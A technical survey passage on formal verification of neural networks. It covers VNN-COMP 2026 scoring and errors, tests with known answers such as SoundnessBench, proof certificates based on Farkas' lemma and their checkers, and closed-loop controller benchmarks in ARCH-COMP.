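Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, the baseline from the first section, to see how much a basic method can do with modest computing resources.

It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. On safeNLP it found the same number of counterexamples as the winner, 662, but proved 161 properties against the winner's 418. The strongest tools are therefore ahead mainly in proofs.

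Some benchmarks no longer distinguish between tools. On MalBeWare, which consists of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, and seven tools solved at least 146. On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple solved 147 of 180, and the best tools solved 152. Almost every CORA instance is either easy enough for SuperSimple to solve or too hard for the best tools to solve within 30 seconds. Kaulen suggests that such benchmarks have limited value for measuring progress.

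SuperSimple does not detect every benchmark of this kind. It solved only 15 of the 60 LinearizeNN instances, but nine other tools solved all 60. LinearizeNN still separates basic tools from good ones, but it cannot show which good tool is best.

SuperSimple can also score low because of how the proposers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two image benchmarks, they removed every instance that basic CROWN could prove. CROWN is one of SuperSimple's two proof methods, and it proved nothing on either benchmark. This result does not mean that basic methods fail on typical images.

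### What the ranking leaves out

**Tuning.** Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark. To limit this, VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers for scripts that generate instances from a random seed, according to its website. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final instances. This prevents tuning to individual instances but not to the type of problem, and some benchmarks, such as ACAS Xu, use a fixed set of properties.

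α,β-CROWN's team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, which makes its fourth place more relevant to ordinary users. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

**Hardware and speed.** Machines that cost the same can suit different workloads. The top eight tools all used the machine with the newer GPU, while the three on the CPU machine finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. But a machine with 64 virtual processors can work on many queries at once, whereas a GPU tool typically uses the whole GPU for one. Suppose a CPU tool needs 60 seconds per query on one processor and a GPU tool needs 2 seconds. The CPU machine could finish 64 queries in about 60 seconds if they do not slow each other down, while the GPU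 machine would need 128 seconds.

Since 2025, the competition has awarded no bonus for speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 0.99 seconds, α,β-CROWN 2.37 and NNV 98.3, and all three got 10 points. Someone with thousands of queries should look at the published running times as well as the scores.

**The strength of the guarantee.** NNV and n2v include a method called conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to estimate a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. An answer based on it is not a proof. SobolBox's unsat answers are not proofs either, as the first section explained, yet it earned 200 of its 450.8 points by solving every instance of two benchmarks. The scoring treats all unsat answers alike, so a user who needs a proof has to find out which method produced each one.

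The organisers can penalise a wrong unsat only if they have evidence against it, usually a counterexample from another tool. Such evidence is unlikely on the ViT benchmark, which tests image transformers, because its proposers removed the instances for which a strong attack had found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT reported unsat on all 200 ViT instances and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN reported it on 123 and scored 61.5. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

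The competition results do not show whether ACT is unusually good at transformers or some of its answers are wrong. Removing its ViT results would not change the ranking, but a tool that always answered unsat would receive the maximum score on a benchmark like this.

Participants both propose benchmarks and vote on them, so they can favour problems that suit their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. On one of them, LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than 9 of the 80 instances. However, α,β-CROWN scored below 100 on only three benchmarks, all of them among those seven, so there is little sign that the team's proposals decided the result.

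The vote also affects which abilities count toward the main ranking. All four benchmarks that require VNN-LIB 2.0 were in the extended track, so handling the new kinds of query did not help tools in that ranking.

Six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to teams that entered tools, though none belongs to the winning team. This is less of a concern because the results files and scoring scripts are public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

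Ranking verifiers with another reasonable scoring formula can change their order. NNV and nnenum swapped places when Kaulen and colleagues tried an alternative formula in 2025. In 2026, Bright would have come fifth instead of seventh if the ranking had counted solved instances.

### Verifiers that complement each other

A ranking also does not show whether the tools solve the same instances. A lower-ranked tool may still be worth running if it solves instances that the top-ranked tool cannot. König (2025) studied this in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. The relevant chapter covers verifiers from around 2022, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its measures remain useful.

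König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each classifier and a limit of one hour per query. The tools ran with their default settings, unlike in the competition. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

Two of the measures describe what a tool adds to a group. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in the group V solves, the marginal contribution of a tool v is

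MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of instances that only v solves. It can be misleading when two tools are alike. Suppose A and B solve the same eight instances, and C solves one other. The marginal contributions are 0 for A and B and 1 for C, although dropping both A and B would lose eight of the nine solved instances.

The Shapley value avoids this problem. A tool's Shapley value is the number of new instances it contributes when tools join an empty group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. A contributes eight instances if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so its value is 4. B's value is also 4, and C's is 1.

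For the three GPU tools on networks with ReLU, König found:

| Tool | Digits: solved of 2,500 | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Photographs: solved of 2,500 | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

On digits, β-CROWN, an earlier version of today's winner, solved the most instances, but none that both of the other verifiers failed to solve. On photographs, BaDNB solved the most, including 250 instances that neither of the others solved.

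Running two tools side by side can therefore solve more instances without extra computing time. Among the CPU tools, Neurify solved 915 of the photograph instances and VeriNet solved 841, with an hour per instance. Together they solved 963 when each tool had half an hour per instance. On digits the gain was smaller, from 1,799 for VeriNet alone to 1,817 for VeriNet and nnenum together.

Some of these differences came from file formats rather than algorithms. Most of the digit instances that Neurify failed to solve involved networks with three-dimensional input, and Neurify accepts only two or four dimensions. Both measures assume that the answers are correct. A tool that wrongly reported unsat on problems no other tool could solve would appear to contribute a lot.

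Adding other verifiers to solve more instances helps less than it used to, at least on the competition's problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all but 209 of the 3,373 regular instances, so all the other tools together could add at most about 6%. A second verifier is now more useful as a check on the first, which works best if the two do not share code. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with a library from the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could lead both tools to the same wrong answer.

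## Checking a verdict without trusting the verifier

Checking the evidence behind a verdict is safer than running a second verifier, which can share errors with the first. Users can check a sat verdict by running the network on the counterexample. Most verifiers supply no evidence for unsat, so users can test the verifier on problems with known answers or choose one that produces a proof certificate.

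### Validating a counterexample

Rounding complicates this check when an output is close to the limit, because the verifier and the program that checks its answer may compute slightly different values. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed the query's conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input set, and a property can be true for the original set but false for the larger one. One tool could then prove the property, another could report a violation, and both would count as correct.

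The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on inputs. For each sat verdict, the organisers

1. discard any outputs in the tool's counterexample file, which some tools left out or computed differently;
2. check that the inputs meet the query's conditions exactly;
3. run the network on these inputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on the CPU of the machine that the team chose;
4. compare the outputs with the query's conditions, and put near misses of up to 0.0001 in a class of their own.

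In the worked example, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the query asks for y > 1. The rule would treat these answers as follows:

| Claimed counterexample | Output | Class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00005, 0) | 1.00005 | Incorrect, because an input exceeds 1 | Penalty |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Incorrect, because the output is far below the limit | Penalty |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Correct with tolerance | Full points, but no effect on other tools |
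| (1, 0), if the query asks for y > 0.8 | 1 | Correct | Full points, and a penalty for any tool that answered unsat |

If the tolerance of 0.0001 applied to inputs as well, (1.00005, 0) would pass, and the true property y ≤ 1 would look false. The input (1, 0) is allowed, but its output equals the limit without exceeding it. A tool that reports (1, 0) as a counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that correctly proves the property. The organisers accept this because ONNX Runtime can round the output of a real violation back to the limit, which makes the two cases look the same. Anyone using the competition's results to find out whether a property is false should therefore count only counterexamples in the exact class.

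The tolerance is the same for every network, although an error of 0.0001 matters far more for outputs around 0.001 than for outputs around 100. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the limit could change class in another environment.

### The errors counted in 2026

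The 2026 results list 1,135 verdicts in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate produced 955 of them, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

The count includes both false claims that a violation exists and correct claims supported by a counterexample that fails the check. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples, and has since fixed it. Agate was credited with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, which fits this explanation. Many of its 955 verdicts may have been right, but the penalty still makes sense because nobody outside the team could have confirmed them.

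For unsat verdicts, the count includes only errors that someone exposed, usually with a counterexample from another tool. SobolBox has only two counted errors, although its unsat answers are not proofs. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v have none, which is encouraging but does not show that they are sound. Some benchmarks come with known answers, and Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using these as the ground truth.

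### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so nothing in the results contradicted the claim. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test verifiers on properties known to be false.

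They trained 26 small networks with hidden counterexamples. For each network, they

1. generated 20 random inputs with random labels, and drew a box around each input;
2. chose a point near a corner of the box for ten of the inputs, and gave it the wrong label;
3. trained the network to give these points their wrong labels by a small margin, and to label everything else in the boxes correctly;
4. attacked the trained network, and discarded every planted counterexample in whose box the attacks found a violation.

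The attacks in the last step were much stronger than those in most verifiers, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The counterexamples are hard to find because they lie so close to correctly labelled inputs. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this distance, it averaged less than 0.001, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. The ten ordinary inputs per network prevent developers from passing the test by never answering unsat.

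Three well-established verifiers reported proofs of properties that the planted counterexamples violate:

| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 of 10 on two networks with average pooling | An error in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes its bounds |
| NeuralSAT | The same 10 | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 30 on two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations | Unknown; its authors suspect the connection to the optimiser Gurobi |

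The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for runs that split on neurons. When the tools split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT gave four. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could read the transformers.

Average pooling replaces each patch of an image with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on the same library, which treated the distance between neighbouring patches as always equal to their width and silently computed wrong bounds for networks where it is not. Comparing the two verifiers would therefore not have revealed the error, which the library's developers have fixed.

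A verifier can pass this test without being sound. Running out of time on a false property doesn't count as an error, and in most cases the verifiers neither proved nor refuted the planted properties within 100 seconds. The test also checks only the operations in its networks. The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition has two networks, built from fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. It contains no average pooling or transformers, so it could not have exposed any of the errors in the table.

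SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, takes its known answers from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 formulas made of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Half of them have a solution and half do not. He then turned each formula into a network whose inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can test a clause. For the clause above, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when b is true and both a and c are false, which is the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other assignment. Other neurons detect inputs between 0 and 1 so that the query can exclude them. The query is therefore satisfiable exactly when the formula has a solution.

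Unlike planted counterexamples, these problems test both verdicts, because Manino knows which properties are true and which are false. But every network has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how verifiers handle convolutions or transformers.

While it runs, ACT also evaluates the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. In the worked example, an upper bound of 0.9 on y would fail this check at (1, 0), where y is 1. The check exposes a wrong bound only if a sample input gives a result outside it.

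### The contents of a proof certificate

Tests with known answers assess a verifier in general, while a certificate supports one particular verdict and remains valid even if the verifier that produced it has many bugs.

For a ReLU network, a certificate has two parts. The first is a tree of case splits. Each split covers two cases for one ReLU: either its input is at least zero and its output equals the input, or its input is at most zero and its output is zero. Once the splits cover enough ReLUs, the remaining conditions are all linear, meaning that they only add variables and multiply them by constants.

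The second part is a list of multipliers for each leaf of the tree, which is a case that the verifier did not split further. Multiplying the conditions by these numbers and adding them up gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. A mathematical result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear conditions contradict each other. If the conditions are Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, the multipliers λ must satisfy

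λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Any solution v would then give 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible.

The worked example needs one split, on the first ReLU. This also settles the second, because its input, x2 − x1, always has the opposite sign. Verifiers call such a conclusion a bound-tightening lemma. The full certificate for y ≤ 1 is:

| Source of the condition | Case A: x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | Case B: x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | Multiplier |
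|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | x1 ≤ 1 | x2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Input limit | −x2 ≤ 0 | −x1 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| First ReLU, from the split | h1 − x1 + x2 = 0 | h1 = 0 | 1 |
| Second ReLU, from the lemma | h2 = 0 | h2 − x2 + x1 = 0 | 1 |
| Output layer | y − h1 − h2 = 0 | y − h1 − h2 = 0 | 1 |
| Query | −y < −1 | −y < −1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **0 < 0** | **0 < 0** | |

In both columns, every variable cancels and the right-hand sides add up to 1 − 1 = 0. The result, 0 < 0, is false, so neither case contains a counterexample. The multipliers are all 1 only because the network is so simple. If the output were 3h1 + 3h2 and the limit were 3, the first four multipliers would be 3.

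If the query asked for y ≥ 1, the sum would be 0 ≤ 0, which is true, so the certificate would fail. It should fail, because (1, 0) satisfies that query. The form of Farkas' lemma above covers only "at most" conditions, so it also requires a total strictly below zero. A checker limited to that form could instead accept a certificate for the query y ≥ 1.0001, where the sum is 0 ≤ −0.0001.

To check a certificate, a program has to

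1. derive the conditions from the network and the query;
2. confirm that the cases cover every possibility;
3. confirm each lemma;
4. confirm that no inequality has a negative multiplier, and add up the conditions in each leaf.

The program doesn't have to search for a useful split or a set of multipliers, which is the hard part of verification. The first step is easy to neglect because a flawless certificate can still concern the wrong problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports an SMT solver whose valid proofs refuted a different problem from the one it received.

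Certificates can also support intermediate results. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a certificate for statements such as cᵀv ≤ τ. This certificate has the same form, except that the conditions, scaled by their multipliers, must add up to an inequality with cᵀv instead of zero on the left and a number no greater than τ on the right. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines such results from several branches. In the worked example, cases A and B each prove y ≤ 1, so a verifier could record y ≤ 1 as a lemma for the whole input set and use it elsewhere without repeating the split.

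### Proof sizes and checking times in Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. As it runs, Marabou records its tree of case splits, with the multipliers for each leaf and lemma. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a false conclusion, the certificate check fails at the affected leaf and the user gets a warning.

These certificates can be very large, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, whereas a counterexample is only one input. No known method produces short certificates for every true property, and finding one would settle a major open question in computer science, whether the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal.

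*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make proofs smaller by removing lemmas. Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it derives it, including many that the final proof never uses. The method works backwards from each leaf, marks the lemmas that the leaf's sum relies on and the lemmas that those rely on, and then deletes all unmarked lemmas.

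A further step removes lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. Suppose the query in the worked example were y > 2.5. The sum in case A would then be 0 < −1.5. Without the lemma that h2 = 0, the checker could still use the simple bound h2 ≤ 1, which changes the sum to 0 < −0.5. This is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. For y > 1, the proof needs the lemma, because without it the sum would be 0 < 1, which is not a contradiction.

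The table gives averages for the version that uses both steps. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each of which has its own list of multipliers.

| Benchmark | Proof size, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after | Verification time in seconds, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | 266 → 295 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | 87 → 93 |
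| CORA (digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |

Checking a proof is usually much faster than verification. But before minimisation, the average CORA proof took longer to check than the average query took to verify. Checking time depends on the number of non-zero multipliers as well as the number of lemmas, so proofs of similar size can take very different times to check.

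The larger gain is in memory. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting unused lemmas, without the further step, raised the number solved to 151, and the other 29 ran out of time rather than memory.

Isac and colleagues tested the proof-producing Marabou on every competition benchmark it could reasonably handle, which was only four of the six in the table. By contrast, α,β-CROWN entered all 24 regular-track benchmarks in the 2026 competition.

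Simplifying the network before verifying it could make proofs smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts. One proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that a property of the simplified network also holds for the original. The simplification comes from CORA, which merges neurons with similar bounds and makes up for the lost detail by adding an interval to the next layer.

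In the worked example, one could remove h2 and let y be h1 plus any number between 0 and 1. This simplification is enough to prove y ≤ 2 without a case split but too coarse to prove y ≤ 1, so for the tighter bound the method would restore some detail and try again. To save time, the method looks for a proof certificate only after an ordinary verifier has returned unsat for the simplified network. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much time it saves.

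### Trusting the checker

A certificate lets the user trust a checker instead of the verifier. The checker is a much smaller program, but it can still contain mistakes. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. The 2022 paper argued for trusting it because it mainly walks through a tree and adds numbers, without any division. But floating-point arithmetic can still introduce rounding errors, which are one of the main reasons for wanting certificates.

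*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker computes exactly, which is slower, so it offers several modes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds formal guarantees for the implementation, including a proof of Farkas' lemma. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed checking the proofs of bound-tightening lemmas as future work for this checker. Until it can check those proofs, its users have to trust the lemmas produced by the verifier, Marabou.

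A result can be checked exactly even if the verifier computed it inexactly. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers compute however they like and then export their multipliers as fractions. The checker accepts a contradiction if no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel exactly, and the total is below zero. With d variables, each leaf needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The worked example has five variables, and each case in its certificate has six multipliers.

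The difficulty is in the exact cancellation. If the right multiplier is 1/3 and the verifier exports 0.3333333, the variables leave a small remainder and the checker rejects the certificate. Marabou's certificates have a form that tolerates this. Marabou writes the network as equations, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. The multipliers combine the equations into one, such as

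c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0

The checker then computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds. If that value is below zero, the equation cannot hold. The variables do not have to cancel, so slightly inaccurate multipliers still give a valid proof as long as the largest value stays below zero.

*TorchLean* defines the network once in the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates from outside solvers. A certificate therefore cannot rely on a different interpretation of the network. However, all of these checkers confirm a statement about the network in exact arithmetic and do not account for rounding in the deployed program.

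Philipp's project shows that verified checkers have become practical, but also that much can still go wrong. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The project's checkers cover certificates from SAT solvers (which handle purely logical formulas), SMT solvers and a third kind of logic solver. Most certificate formats have two checkers, written by separate agents and verified with different tools. The SMT checkers accept Farkas multipliers for linear arithmetic, the same kind of step that ReLU certificates need. In the evaluation, the project certified all 3,726 SMT queries from 20 Rust packages.

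Philipp found errors that undermine soundness in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. An early version of one of his own checkers also had a gap, because its formal proof covered the checking but not the line that reported the result. When a test deliberately swapped its exit commands, that version still passed formal verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

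### Witnesses in software verification

SV-COMP, the yearly competition for tools that verify ordinary programs, already requires evidence for many of its verdicts. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček) reports on the 2026 edition. A tool that finds an error supplies a violation witness. A tool that reports a program as correct supplies a correctness witness, which can contain invariants, facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. Separate programs called validators then confirm or refute the witness. In 2026, 16 validators for C programs checked about 229,000 witnesses.

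| | SV-COMP 2026 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer for each problem | Yes | Only for some benchmarks |
| Evidence for a violation | Violation witness | Counterexample |
| Evidence for a proof | Correctness witness, where a format exists | None |
| Who checks the evidence | Independent validators | The organisers, with ONNX Runtime |

Where SV-COMP requires a witness, a correct verdict earns points only if at least one validator confirms it. Verifiers have 15 minutes of processor time per problem, while validators have 1.5 minutes for a violation witness and 5 for a correctness witness. The organisers lowered the limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

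A correctness witness is weaker evidence than the certificate in the worked example. It gives the validator useful facts, but the validator may still have to do some verification of its own, and can fail or make a mistake. Validators sometimes disagree, and when a witness has no known answer, SV-COMP scores them by a vote, which counts if at least two validators reach a decision and 75% of them agree. Farkas multipliers need no vote, because checking them only requires computing the sum and seeing whether it is a contradiction.

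In 2026, SV-COMP had no correctness witnesses for memory safety or for its categories of programs with arrays and floating-point numbers. A neural network translated into C consists mostly of arrays and floating-point arithmetic, so the witness formats would help little in certifying one.

SV-COMP's process for introducing new formats would suit neural network verification better than the formats themselves would. When few validators can read a format, SV-COMP supports it only in a demonstration mode. Tools may submit witnesses in that format and validators examine them, but the results do not affect the score. VNN-COMP could do the same for proof certificates while only a few verifiers produce them.

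### Why networks have no common certificate format

SAT solvers have a common certificate format partly because one simple rule covers most of their reasoning. In LRAT, one of the formats that Philipp's checkers read, each step adds a new clause and lists the earlier clauses that imply it. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" imply x. Combined with x, the clauses "not x or y" and "not x or not y" give a contradiction. A checker only has to follow the references, whichever solver produced them.

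Neural network verifiers use more varied reasoning. Marabou's certificates cover case splits and functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. α,β-CROWN also handles curved functions such as sigmoid and sine, which it encloses between straight lines. A certificate for a network with curved functions must also prove that the lines enclose the curve. Isac and colleagues expect support for this reasoning to be inherently more complex. A format that covered every verifier would need many rules, and each would make the checker larger and harder to trust.

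Until version 2.0, VNN-LIB also gave developers no exact statement to certify. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so two checkers could interpret the same network differently and disagree about a certificate.

Competition teams have little reason to produce certificates, since an unsat verdict earns the same points without one. Recording a proof takes memory, and Elboher and colleagues point out that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations to do it. Fast GPU tools usually compute their bounds with rounding, so an exact checker might reject a correct verdict because one bound is off by a tiny amount.

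A common format for ReLU networks alone looks achievable. Many verifiers already derive linear bounds and split on ReLUs, and Gokavarapu's certificates express both steps without reference to a particular solver. Interest is also growing. Ladner and colleagues cite proof-generation work from NeuralSAT's developers as well as Marabou's. A format limited to splits, lemmas and multipliers would leave out transformers and the power-grid networks, but it would cover ACAS Xu, safeNLP and most of the image classifiers in the competition.

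## Describing closed-loop problems, where a network controls a physical system

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, and that state becomes the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed-loop system, and the machine or process under control is called the plant. A network whose individual outputs all look reasonable can still drive the plant into an unsafe state after 50 steps. The property therefore has to describe the plant's behaviour over time, and the verifier needs the plant's equations as well as the network.

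The main public test of such verifiers is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. (Hybrid systems change smoothly but also make sudden jumps.) One of its categories covers neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on that category's 12 benchmarks.

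### One benchmark in full

In the single pendulum benchmark, a ball sits on a massless rod, and a motor turns the rod with a torque T set by the network.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| State | x1, the angle from upright in radians; x2, the angular velocity |
| Equations of motion | dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = (g/L)·sin x1 + (T − c·x2)/(m·L²) |
| Constants | mass m = 0.5, length L = 0.5, friction c = 0, gravity g = 1 |
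| Controller | a network that receives x1 and x2 and returns T |
| Starting states | x1 in [1.0, 1.175] and x2 in [0, 0.2] |
| Control period | 0.05 seconds |
| Time horizon | 1 second |
| Requirement | x1 stays in [0, 1] from 0.5 to 1 second |

With these constants, the second equation becomes dx2/dt = 2·sin x1 + 8T. Gravity is set to 1 here, not the usual 9.81. Changing it to 9.81 would make gravity's pull almost ten times as strong, which would change the verification problem.

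The network reads the state every 0.05 seconds, and the torque stays constant until the next reading. This arrangement is called sample-and-hold. A verifier that computes reachable sets works through the second like this:

1. Start with the box of starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every torque the network can return for them.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the pendulum can reach in the next 0.05 seconds.
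4. Repeat from the states at the end of that period, 20 times in all.
5. Check that every angle between 0.5 and 1 second lies in [0, 1].

The sets in steps 2 and 3 are usually larger than the exact sets, which are too hard to compute, and the excess carries over into the next period. JuliaReach, one of the four tools, split the starting box into 12 smaller boxes to limit this excess. Another tool, CORA, could prove nothing on a spacecraft docking benchmark because its sets grew too fast, although its simulations looked stable.

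The competition also defines discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, which move the state in a straight line over each time step. The pendulum moves slightly differently in this version, so anyone reporting a proof has to specify which version it covers. From an angle of 1.175 and a velocity of 0.2, with no torque, the angle after one step is 1.1850 in discrete time and about 1.1873 under the original equations.

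### Writing requirements over time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common notation for requirements of this kind. The pendulum's requirement is

□[0.5, 1] (x1 ≥ 0 ∧ x1 ≤ 1)

The box □ means "at every moment in this interval", and ∧ means "and". A diamond, ◇, would mean "at some moment in this interval".

An STL formula is true or false for a given run, but it also has a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating it. For a simple condition such as x1 ≤ 1, the value is the margin, 1 − x1, which is negative if the condition fails. For "and", it is the smallest of the values of the conditions being joined. For □, it is the smallest value over the time interval, and for ◇ it is the largest.

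Suppose a simulation of the pendulum gives these angles:

| Time in seconds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle x1 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Margin to 0 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Margin to 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The smallest margin is 0.04, so the robustness is 0.04 and the run narrowly satisfies the formula. If the first angle were 1.02, the robustness would be −0.02 and the run would violate the formula. The six samples do not show the angle at times between them, so the list should include its time step.

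Robustness values can mislead when a formula mixes units. One car requirement in the competition is that the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. If the engine reaches 3,500, the formula holds with a robustness of at least 500, whether the car's speed is 10 or 40. A search guided by this number gets no information about the speed until it has brought the engine below 3,000. ForeSee, a tool in a related category, uses a different definition of robustness to avoid this problem.

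### The 2026 results

Some of the 12 benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 instances.

| Tool | Instances with a result | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

*ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how teams submit their tools. A team uploads a zip file containing the code and a Dockerfile, which lists all the software the tool needs. A common server runs the tool, stores the verdicts in a standard CSV file and shows the team a log. The team can correct mistakes and resubmit before publishing, and the code and results then go into a public archive. Holzinger and Ladner judged all four tools repeatable.

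The published tables give a verdict and a running time for each instance, but do not rank the tools. Running every tool on one server makes the times more comparable, and some differences are large. On a quadrotor benchmark, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. However, the teams knew the benchmarks in advance and could tune their tools to them. The server's specification also lists no GPU, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one.

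The verdicts are harder to compare than the times, because the tools did not always solve the same problem:

- **Feedback.** immrax cannot model sample-and-hold, so it assumes that the network adjusts the torque continuously. It found a violation in the single pendulum, while the other three tools proved the requirement. Both answers can be right, since they concern different systems.
- **Starting states.** CORA's table marks the CartPole benchmark as proved, with an asterisk, because CORA used a box with each side cut to 40% of its length. In four dimensions, that box has less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor requirement only for a smaller box, but recorded "unknown".
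- **Pilot behaviour.** In VerticalCAS, an aircraft benchmark, a pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools instead always picked the middle acceleration or always the worst. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, three tools report a proof with the middle choice, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation with the worst. The requirement as written is therefore false, although JuliaReach's table, which covers only the middle choice, shows a proof.

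Repeatability checks cannot find such differences. They confirm that the same code gives the same answer again, not that it describes the intended problem.

### No shared input format

The tools have no common format for the whole problem. Sasaki and colleagues supply the plants as MATLAB functions, the requirements as plain text and most of the networks in ONNX. Each team then extracts the equations and builds the closed loop in its own tool.

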